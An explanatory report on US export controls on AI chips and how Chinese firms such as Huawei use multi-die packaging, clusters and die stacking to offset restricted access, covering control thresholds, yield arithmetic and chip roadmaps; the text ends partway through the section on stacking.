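# How Chinese firms get more AI from restricted chips: chiplet packaging, large clusters and efficient algorithms

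## What do the US chip controls restrict, and what do they leave open?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the artificial intelligence (AI) chips that Chinese companies can buy, along with the memory those chips need and the machines for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, writes the rules. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls the 2022 package the biggest shift in US policy on technology exports to China in decades. BIS has since tightened, loosened and rewritten the rules several times, most recently on 19 November 2026. Chinese firms have kept building large AI models, and many of their engineering choices follow from which chip properties the rules limit.

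### The parts of an AI chip

An AI chip has several parts. The logic die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, does the arithmetic. In Nvidia's H100, the 2022 processor that the industry uses as a benchmark, the logic die measures 814 square millimetres and has about 80 billion transistors. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the logic die store the model's numbers and feed them to it. The logic die and memory sit on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring, and the package, a protective housing, connects everything to a circuit board. Circuits along the edge of the logic die link the chip to other chips, because a single chip would take too long to train a large model.

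A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts every parameter to reduce the error. Developers run this on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means using the finished model, which reads a prompt (a stage called prefill) and then produces an answer one token at a time (decode).

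Arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and link speed can each limit this work. A rough calculation for the H100 shows how much longer memory can take than arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 billion bytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads every parameter from memory and does about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. The H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the reading takes about 21 milliseconds. At its peak of nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the logic die spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

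Operators ease the memory limit in decode by serving many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters yields many tokens, but memory usually remains the limit. In prefill and training, the chip processes many tokens for each read of the parameters, so arithmetic speed matters most, provided the links between chips keep up. Chips that train a model together must exchange intermediate results at every step, and they sit idle if the links are slow. A rule that limits one of these speeds may therefore slow training a lot and inference very little, or the reverse.

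### Four targets: chips, tools, memory and manufacture

Nvidia designs its processors in California, but TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes them in Taiwan. BIS controls their export through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that the version of the rule for advanced processors applies worldwide. BIS kept that scope in its latest revision.

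Under the October 2022 controls, a finished chip needed a licence for China, which BIS would normally refuse, if it both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic performance and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers chips that met only one of these thresholds. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one based on die area. According to Reuters, the change was meant to catch more chips and stop designers from engineering products just below the thresholds. The 2023 revision also extended the controls to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries, which had been able to buy chips their parents could not.

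Controls on chipmaking tools are meant to keep China from making its own equivalents of the restricted chips. The 2022 package required licences for American equipment going to Chinese factories that make logic chips at the "16/14 nm" generation, or process node, or newer. (Smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area.) Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, are the most important of these tools. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the newest nodes rely on, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Since 2023 the Netherlands has also required licences for the better machines of the previous type. BIS added 24 more types of tool in December 2024. Chinese factories can still reach nodes around 7 nm by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, but this takes longer and produces more defective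 dies.

In December 2024, the US also imposed its first control on HBM as a separate product. The rule covers memory stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a threshold that every HBM generation used in current AI chips exceeds. It exempts memory already packaged with a processor. Chinese chip designers therefore cannot order HBM stacks from the South Korean and American firms that dominate the market, but Chinese buyers of licensed Nvidia processors still get the memory packaged with them.

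A Chinese company can also design an advanced chip and pay a foreign factory (a foundry) to make it. In late 2024 analysts found TSMC dies inside AI processors from Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, although US rules had barred TSMC from serving Huawei since 2020. The dies had apparently come through another customer. BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, under which foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or newer is a restricted data-centre processor. They could overcome this presumption if BIS had approved the designer or the designer qualified as authorised. They could also do so if the foundry or an approved packager showed that the finished package held fewer than 30 billion transistors, well under half the H100's count.

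### How the rules measure a chip

BIS scores arithmetic by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of a neural network, is a multiplication followed by an addition, and the factor of 2 counts these as separate operations. Bit length is the number of bits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Including it keeps the score roughly the same across number formats. For example, a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones has the same TPP for both.

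The test that BIS added in 2023 is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area is the total area of the logic dies in the package that use non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. The industry adopted these transistors at about the 16/14 nm generation. Area on older, planar silicon does not count, so a designer cannot lower the score by adding cheap blank dies from an old production line.

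Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing that by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 19.4.

The October 2023 rule puts a data-centre chip in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. For chips in the next band down, sellers must notify BIS before shipping to China, and BIS may then require a licence. This band covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

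BIS included density in the formula because buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by combining many small chips. Suppose a designer divides the H100's logic die into quarters and sells each as a separate product. Each has a TPP of about 3,950, under the 4,800 limit, and a customer could wire four of them together to recover the original performance. But each also has a quarter of the area, so its density is still 19.4 and BIS still blocks the sale. To get under the density limit, a designer has to slow the chip down or spread the same arithmetic over more silicon, which raises its cost.

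Chips with a TPP below 1,600, however, fall outside both categories whatever their density, so an H100 cut into ten pieces, each with a TPP of about 1,580, would pass. The buyer would then need ten packages to replace each H100, and traffic that used to stay on a single die would have to cross much slower links between packages. Joining the ten pieces in one package before export would not avoid the controls, because BIS adds up the TPP of all the dies in a package.

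### The H800 and the H20

Nvidia designed two processors for China around these numbers, one for each version of the rule. The scores below follow from its published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
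| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule. It kept the H100's computing speed and memory but cut the speed of the links between chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. The H800 matched the H100 on tasks that fit on one chip but lost a good deal of performance when training a model across many. Careful software could recover some of that loss. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model on H800s by arranging the work so that less data had to cross the links. The 2023 rule ended sales of the H800 because it dropped the link-speed limit and set a new TPP limit, which the chip exceeded by more than three times.

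With the H20, Nvidia instead cut arithmetic speed by 85%, restored the full link speed, and made the memory faster and larger, at 96 gigabytes instead of 80. The resulting TPP of about 2,370 is just under the 2,400 at which the lower band begins, and the density of 2.9 is just under the other threshold of 3.2. The chip is poor value for training, but it can beat the H100 at decode, where memory is the bottleneck. By the calculation above, it would read the 70-billion-parameter model in 17.5 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the H100.

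In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20. Nvidia told investors that the requirement would also apply to any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which the published thresholds covered. The administration reversed course three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Even so, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company was "100% out of China" and that its market share there had gone from 95% to zero (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*).

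### What Nvidia can sell to China now

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times that of the H20. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's rival MI325X, and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the exporter pays a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country for testing.

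By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 21 applications for a total of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips, out of more than 3.4 million requested. These figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as reported by the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh in *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). Of the approved chips, 150,000 were for the internet company Tencent and its subsidiaries, and 75,000 were for its competitor Alibaba.

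Far fewer H200s reached Chinese data centres because Beijing, which wants its companies to buy domestic processors, restricted imports. The first entered in August under Chinese import licences, and each buyer had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting approval to cross, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so it counted those chips as already there.

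On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed "Hopper" data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any. The halt covers both the H20 and the H200, which belong to the Hopper generation. Kress gave no reason. Official US policy has not changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 remained the most advanced chip open to Chinese buyers and that he expected no change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Washington never cleared Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and the current generation, Rubin, is more advanced still, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

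Shipments might resume because Huang, the leading advocate of selling to China, returned to his post within two weeks of resigning on 12 November. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* describes his return as a victory in Chinese eyes. But shipments would still need Beijing's consent, which has been harder to get than Washington's.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

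*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the latest revision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is mainly aimed at remote use of restricted chips. Earlier controls stopped a Chinese company from buying a restricted chip but let it rent the same chip in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. BIS published the revision as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

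Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, a small installation by the standards of AI training. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among several sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" that share workloads as one. The requirement also applies if a data centre buys its chips legitimately and later takes on such customers. Centres that served them before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users, are exempt, a considerable concession to companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

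Other provisions require licences for advanced chips going to non-American buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of onward smuggling. After two weeks, the practical effect of all these rules is still unclear. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the agency's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

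The foundry rules matter more for anyone who designs chips out of several dies. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS removed two of the ways a foundry or packaging company could overcome the January 2025 presumption when the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, China, certain other countries of concern or the five newly controlled countries. The designer must now generally have BIS approval or qualify as authorised. A small transistor count and the absence of HBM no longer clear a chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The article wrongly presents the presumption itself as new; Morrison Foerster traces it to the foundry due diligence rule. The practical effect may be wide. Tom's Hardware cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC has held back several shipments to Chinese and other customers while it checks them.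 A source in that report also expected delays for smartphone and car chips.

This matters for chiplets, which are dies designed to be joined in one package and act as one chip. A foundry that makes a modest die cannot tell whether the customer will use it alone or put eight of them side by side, which is presumably why the 2025 rule was based on the transistor count of the finished package. Under that test, a Chinese designer with a modest product could still use TSMC. Now the designer has to satisfy BIS about itself, whatever the size of the die. The new remote-access control does not cover HBM sold as separate stacks, which remains under the December 2024 rule.

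### What remains open

These measures have little practical effect on a die that a Chinese factory makes and a Chinese company packages. TPP and performance density decide what foreign sellers may ship, but Huawei does not need to pass either test to sell a processor in Shenzhen. Low density would mark an export product as deliberately weakened, whereas it only makes a domestic one cost more. If older transistors do less per square millimetre, a Chinese designer can use more silicon area and put several dies in each package. The supply of working dies and HBM limits this approach, and the tool and memory controls restrict both.

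The thresholds for finished chips also apply to each chip separately. They have not included link speed since 2023, and no limit like the 12-million one on foreign data centres applies inside China. A company that cannot get a strong processor can link a larger number of weak ones if it can make or buy enough of them, power them, and keep the links from becoming the bottleneck.

The remaining route is to get the same result with less computation by changing the model and how developers train and run it. US chip rules do not restrict this. The closest they came was a control on exporting model weights, the trained parameters, in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS never enforced that rule, and it formally rescinded the control in the same November document that closed off the rented data centres.

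## How does joining several dies in one package make up for older transistors?

A chip designer who cannot get smaller transistors can still get more of them by using more silicon, and Huawei plans on that basis. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen, repeated his forecast that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time" and said Huawei would have to build on the nodes it could get.

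The densest process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, is N+3, which fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits 224 million. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports a teardown of a Huawei phone chip that put N+3's density 38% behind that of Intel's 18A process. These figures describe the densest circuits a process can print. Whole chips average less, but the ratio between N3P and N+3 is a fair guide, so a designer using N+3 needs about twice the area to fit as many transistors as Nvidia gets on N3P.

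### Why not make one bigger die?

A lithography machine prints a wafer one field at a time, and a die cannot be larger than one field. On current machines the field measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. The H100's logic die nearly fills it at 814 square millimetres, so a designer who needs twice that area has to use a second die.

Defects usually make large dies impractical well before that limit. A speck of dust or a badly printed line can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to catch one. If defects fall at random, the expected yield (the share of dies that work) is:

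Y = exp(−A × D)

A is the area of the die and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area, so A × D is the average number of fatal defects per die. The formula gives the chance that a die has none. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a design that yields 50% would yield 25% at twice the size.

SMIC does not publish its defect density. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 square millimetres, yields 70%. Solving for D gives −ln(0.70) ÷ 137, or about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre (one per 385 square millimetres). The table applies that density to larger dies. Its wafer counts are the area of a standard 300-millimetre wafer divided by the area of the die, without subtracting the partial dies lost at the round edge.

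| Die area | Expected yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 516 | 361 |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 177 | 62 |
| 665 mm² | 18% | 106 | 19 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 88 | 11 |

Large dies probably yield better than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and because manufacturers can still sell damaged dies with the faulty parts switched off. Nvidia, for instance, puts 144 compute blocks on the H100's die and sells it with 132 enabled. The 70% is an assumption, so the table is better for comparing die sizes than for estimating SMIC's actual yields.

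### Why the dies have to pass a test first

Splitting a large die in two does not by itself raise the share of working chips. Suppose a single die with 800 square millimetres of logic works 12% of the time, and a die half that size works 35% of the time. If a packager joins two of the smaller dies without testing them first, both must work, and the chance of that is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, the same as for the single large die.

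The gain comes from testing each die and discarding the bad ones before joining the rest. On these assumptions, a wafer yields 62 working halves, enough for 31 finished chips instead of 11. That is nearly three times as many chips of the same total area, for the same amount of lithography.

Engineers do most of this testing while the dies are still on the wafer, by pressing fine probes onto their contacts. The probes cannot run a die at full power and speed, so a few weak dies pass the test but fail later, after the packager has joined them to good parts.

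### How the package goes together

After the test, a saw or laser cuts the wafer into dies. The packager places the good ones face down on the interposer, where tiny solder bumps connect each die to the copper wiring. Memory stacks, which arrive already assembled, go beside the logic on the same interposer. Each current-generation HBM stack has 1,024 data lines, too many wires for an ordinary circuit board, but an interposer has room for them because a factory prints its wiring with the same kind of equipment it uses for chips. The packager then mounts the interposer on a larger base, the substrate, adds a lid to carry heat away, and tests the finished chip. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate".

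How closely the logic dies behave like one chip depends on the bandwidth between them. Nvidia advertises 10 terabytes a second between the two dies of its Blackwell processors, which is more than their memory supplies, so software can treat the pair as a single processor. Huawei engineers put the bandwidth of the equivalent link in the Ascend 910C, the company's main AI chip of 2025, at about 0.54 terabytes a second, a sixth of the package's memory bandwidth. A program therefore runs well on the 910C only if each die mostly uses the memory stacks on its own side.

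Even a wide link adds delay. A signal that leaves a die passes through a transmitter, a solder bump, the interposer, another bump and a receiver, which takes some nanoseconds longer than staying on the die. But Xu gives a delay of 2.1 microseconds for Huawei's newest links between cabinets, hundreds of times the delay added between dies.

Moving data between dies also uses energy. At half a picojoule per bit, a plausible figure for short interposer wires, moving 10 terabytes a second takes about 40 watts. Older transistors add more to power use than the links do, because they need more energy for each operation and designers compensate by using more silicon. All of this heat is released in one package, a few millimetres from memory that holds its data less reliably as it warms. Silicon and the substrate also expand at different rates, so a large package can warp as it heats and crack its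 connections.

Nvidia had similar trouble in 2024, when it delayed Blackwell after a design flaw cut Blackwell's yield. Press reports at the time traced the flaw to the part that joins the chip's two dies.

A failed package also wastes money, because its parts had already passed their tests. Epoch AI assumes in its production estimates that 80% of Huawei's packages work. A 910C holds two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so at that rate Huawei would lose 40 good dies and 160 memory stacks for every 100 packages it starts. If each of the ten parts carries the same risk, an 80% yield means about 98% success per part, and a package with twenty parts would work 64% of the time. Testing dies before packaging therefore solves the yield problem on the wafer but leaves a smaller one in the package, which grows with the number of dies.

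### An early example: Biren's BR100

Biren, a Shanghai start-up, showed in 2022 how well this method can work when a good factory makes the dies. Its BR100 joined two dies with a combined area of 1,074 square millimetres, which TSMC made on a 7 nm process. By Biren's own figures, the package held 77 billion transistors, close to the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, which was made on a newer node, and its peak 16-bit speed was 1,024 trillion operations a second, slightly above the H100's 989 trillion. Biren made up for the older transistors by using about a third more silicon than the H100, but the H100's memory was about twice as fast.

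Biren's BR100 depended on TSMC for both its dies and its packaging. Press reports in October 2022 said TSMC had suspended production for Biren after the new US controls, and the chip never became a serious rival to Nvidia's. A Chinese designer today has to build this kind of multi-die chip with SMIC's yields and a Chinese packager.

### From the Ascend 910C to the Ascend 950

The 910C joins two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Xu says that a system of 384 of them delivers up to 300 PFLOPS (300,000 trillion operations a second), or about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second per chip. That is 79% of the H100's speed, using 63% more logic silicon.

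In practice the gap is wider. DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the export controls. The analysis later describes the H100 as "60 percent better", which would be a smaller gap, but it attributes the first figure to DeepSeek. Software probably explains some of the difference between 79% and 60%, and the slow link between the dies may too, but nobody has published a test that separates the two.

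Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, uses two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Its total peak speed is also lower than that of the chip it replaces. The table compares both Huawei chips with Nvidia's H100 and its B300, the top version of Blackwell. The TPP scores are calculated from the manufacturers' peak speeds.

| Chip | Logic silicon | TPP | TPP per mm² | Memory bandwidth |
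|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 814 mm² | 15,800 | 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s |
| B300 (2025) | about 1,600 mm² | 54,000 | about 34 | 8 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | about 1,330 mm² | 12,500 | 9.4 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | about 800 mm² | 8,000 | 10 | 4 TB/s |

Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies to improve yield. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950. On a production line with the defect density assumed above, about 18% of the old 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of the new 400-square-millimetre dies. A wafer would give about 9 working pairs of old dies or 31 of new ones. Each new pair does only 64% as much arithmetic as an old pair, but a wafer of new dies would still do about twice as much in total.

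McGuire sees the drop in performance as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make AI chips for Huawei, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier ones. This fits well with the yield explanation, but both are inferences, because Huawei has not said why it shrank the die. The score per square millimetre rose slightly, which suggests that the chip is slower mainly because the die is smaller, not because the design is worse.

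It might have risen more, since the 950 uses the denser N+3 process, but Huawei used some of the silicon for other things. Xu lists more hardware for vector calculations, finer-grained access to memory and chip-to-chip links two and a half times as fast. The chip also gained circuits that let programmers write code in a style closer to what they use on Nvidia's hardware.

Packaging also lets Huawei sell the same logic die with different memory beside it. The 950DT in the table, for training and decode, has 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, has 128 gigabytes of cheaper memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, partly because Huawei can get little HBM. The 950PR came out first, in March 2026. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* (2026) compares it with the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China. The figure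 in the title is about right for arithmetic, since the 950PR's TPP is 3.4 times the H20's. But the H20 reads its memory two and a half times as fast, so it should still be the better chip for decode.

### How far behind Nvidia is the 950?

With 8-bit numbers, the 950 peaks at 1 PFLOPS, half the speed of the H100, which began shipping in 2022. But the 950DT's memory is about 20% faster than the H100's, which helps most in decode.

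The 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of the B300 and far less computing power. Epoch AI puts the B300 at 13.5 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, 6.75 times the 950's 2 PFLOPS. A factor of two comes from the B300's two dies, both close to the size limit, which give it about twice the logic silicon. The remaining factor of 3.4 comes from denser transistors, higher power, clock speed and the design of the arithmetic units, including Nvidia's heavy investment in 4-bit calculation.

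Price narrows the gap. The 950DT has no authoritative price, but Epoch AI assumes $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. If the 950DT cost $30,000, it would also trail on memory bandwidth per dollar. Chinese companies cannot legally import the B300, so the comparison is more useful for judging how efficiently Huawei can produce computing power than for predicting what its customers will choose.

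All the figures for the 950 are Huawei's own peak specifications, and no outsider has published a thorough test. Epoch AI thinks the gap with Nvidia is wider in real use than on paper, because Nvidia's software is more mature and uses more of the chip's capacity.

### The road to the Ascend 970

In September 2025 Xu set out a plan to double computing power with each generation, from 1 PFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic for the 950 to 2 for the 960 and 4 for the 970 at the end of 2028. Smaller transistors cannot provide much of that increase. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950, and the 970 to move to a successor, N+4, that is only about 20% denser. It concludes that most of the gain has to come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both.

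The denser process accounts for a factor of 1.2 in the planned fourfold gain, which leaves a factor of 3.3. If Huawei's design does the same work per transistor at the same clock speed, the 970 needs about 2,700 square millimetres of logic. That area could be split into seven dies the size of the 950's or a little over three at the size limit. Large dies would waste most of each wafer at the defect density assumed above, while seven small ones plus memory would crowd the package and create many ways for it to fail.

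Huawei revised the plan in September 2026. The original had only one 960 model. The new figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, and arrows mark changes from the 2025 version.

| Chip | Release | 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 4-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 → Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 TB/s |
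| 960PR | Q4 2027 → Q3 2027 | 2 | 4 → 8 | 2.4 TB/s |
| 970 | Q4 2028 → 2028 | 4 → 3.6 | 8 → 14 | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 (preliminary) | 2029 (new) | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 TB/s |

The 8-bit gain from the 950 to the 970 is now 3.6 times instead of 4, which still implies about three times the logic silicon, or 2,400 square millimetres. The 4-bit gain has grown to seven times, but packaging does not have to supply all of it. Tom's Hardware infers that Huawei has substantially reworked its low-precision circuits, since the 960PR's 4-bit speed is now double what was planned while its 8-bit speed is unchanged. Smaller numbers need smaller multipliers, so more multipliers fit into the same area. This mostly benefits inference, where 4-bit calculation is already practical. Developers still do most training with longer numbers.

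Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to stack logic dies in an Ascend chip before 2030, and until then side-by-side packaging is Huawei's main way to add transistors. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) describes the 970 and 980 as "featuring the new Tao architecture", which might suggest stacking, but Tau is Huawei's name for a broad effort to cut the time that a system spends moving and processing data. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) credits a "Tau Scaling Law" for the gains and does not mention stacking.

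The new dates are uncertain. Under the revised plan, the 960DT would become available one quarter after the 950DT. But in a question-and-answer session that Huawei (2026) published on 30 September, Xu said that the large systems built on the 950DT were still in testing and that large-scale supply would start at the end of the year or early in 2027. Either the 960DT will follow the 950DT almost immediately, or "available" means something less than volume production. Huawei has not published the number or size of the dies in the 960 or the 970, so outsiders cannot yet check whether its packaging plans match its performance targets.

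### Can Chinese companies do the packaging?

Chinese companies are much more competitive in packaging than in making transistors. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly and packaging to China for decades, and Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as the firms that built up expertise and scale this way. JCET, the largest of the three, bought the Singaporean packager STATS ChipPAC in 2015. Tongfu took over two of AMD's packaging plants, in Suzhou and Malaysia, in 2016 and still packages processors for AMD.

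Packaging also depends less on the machines that China cannot buy. The wiring on an interposer is many times coarser than the wiring on an advanced logic die, so older lithography tools can print it. For similar reasons, Asia Times calls Chinese packaging "relatively immune to US technology blocks", in contrast with wafer fabrication, where sanctions have seriously slowed China.

That judgement holds better for ordinary packaging than for the large packages in AI chips. Phone and PC processors need neither a big interposer nor eight memory stacks, so experience with them carries over only in part. Chinese packagers do make AI packages with interposers, but they publish little about their yields. Epoch AI says that Huawei's roadmap depends heavily on these partners, and that a low yield at any step would reduce the number of chips and raise their cost. Even a good packager cannot make up for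 a shortage of HBM, which it receives as finished stacks.

Huawei has little alternative to these firms. The US foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 also covers packaging companies, and the November 2026 revision made it even harder for a Chinese designer to use a foreign one. A Chinese packager working on SMIC's dies can ignore the rule.

### Nvidia joins dies too

Joining dies improves Huawei's absolute performance more than its position relative to Nvidia, because Nvidia also joins dies, and its dies are better. Blackwell has two logic dies near the size limit and eight stacks of HBM. For Rubin, Nvidia moves the input/output circuits onto separate small dies, which leaves more of the main dies for arithmetic. TSMC plans to increase the largest CoWoS package from 5.5 times the size of a lithography field in 2026 to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. That area must hold the memory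 as well as the logic.

Epoch AI expects TSMC's leading process to keep about twice the density of SMIC's through 2030. If Rubin's two main dies are again close to the size limit, Huawei would need about 3,300 square millimetres of N+3 silicon, or eight dies the size of the 950's, to match their transistor count. A wafer with 62 working dies would be enough for fewer than eight such chips, before packaging losses.

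Before September 2026, McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to go from five times the performance of Huawei's best to seventeen times by the second half of 2027, and Epoch AI forecast about 17.5 times for the same year. Huawei's new release dates and 4-bit speeds point to a smaller gap. Rubin reaches 35 PFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic for training and 50 for inference, according to Tom's Hardware. If Huawei's 960DT arrives on time with 4 PFLOPS, Rubin would be about nine times as fast for training. It would be about six times as fast for inference as the 960PR, at 8 PFLOPS. The 970, at 14 PFLOPS, would slightly outperform Nvidia's B300 in 2028, three years after the B300 began shipping.

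## Can stacking logic dies on top of each other replace smaller transistors?

Side-by-side packaging gives a chip more silicon, but Nvidia can do the same with better dies. In the longer term, Huawei plans to bond one logic die on top of another, which fits more transistors into the same footprint and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei already sells a phone chip that works this way, but doing the same with a large AI chip is much harder.

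### Tau Scaling and LogicFolding

He Tingbo, the president of Huawei's semiconductor business, presented the plan on 25 May 2026 at the IEEE International Symposium on Circuits and Systems (ISCAS), an engineering conference. As Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026) recounts, she argued that smaller transistors had been useful largely because they made signals arrive sooner. The delay along a wire depends on its time constant:

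τ = R × C

R is the wire's resistance and C is its capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change the wire's voltage. A longer wire has more of both, so its delay grows roughly with the square of its length. Designers limit the delay by adding buffers (small amplifiers) along the wire, which take up area and use power. Huawei's "Tau Scaling Law" is a programme for reducing delays at every level, from the transistor to the links between chips.

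LogicFolding, the part of the programme that stacks dies, splits a single block of circuitry, such as a processor core, between two layers, so parts that would sit far apart on a flat die can sit one above the other. The slowest signal path in a block limits its clock speed, so shortening that path lets the block run faster, or at the same speed on a lower voltage. In *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), He Tingbo reports that wires on folded paths are 20% shorter in typical cores and up to 70% shorter on some critical paths. In one block, folding also cut the number of buffers in the clock network, which keeps the circuits in step, from 43,600 to 19,000.

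### Why solder bumps are too coarse

Splitting a processor core across two stacked dies requires a huge number of connections between them. The number that fit depends on their pitch, the distance from the centre of one connection to the centre of the next. Halving the pitch fits four times as many into the same area.

| Type of connection | Pitch | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Solder microbumps | about 40 µm | about 600 |
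| Hybrid bonding in some advanced logic chips | about 10 µm | 10,000 |
| Huawei's 2026 phone chip | 1.5 µm | 440,000 |
| Huawei's 2027 phone chip | 1 µm | 1 million |
| Huawei's target within three years | 0.72 µm | 1.9 million |

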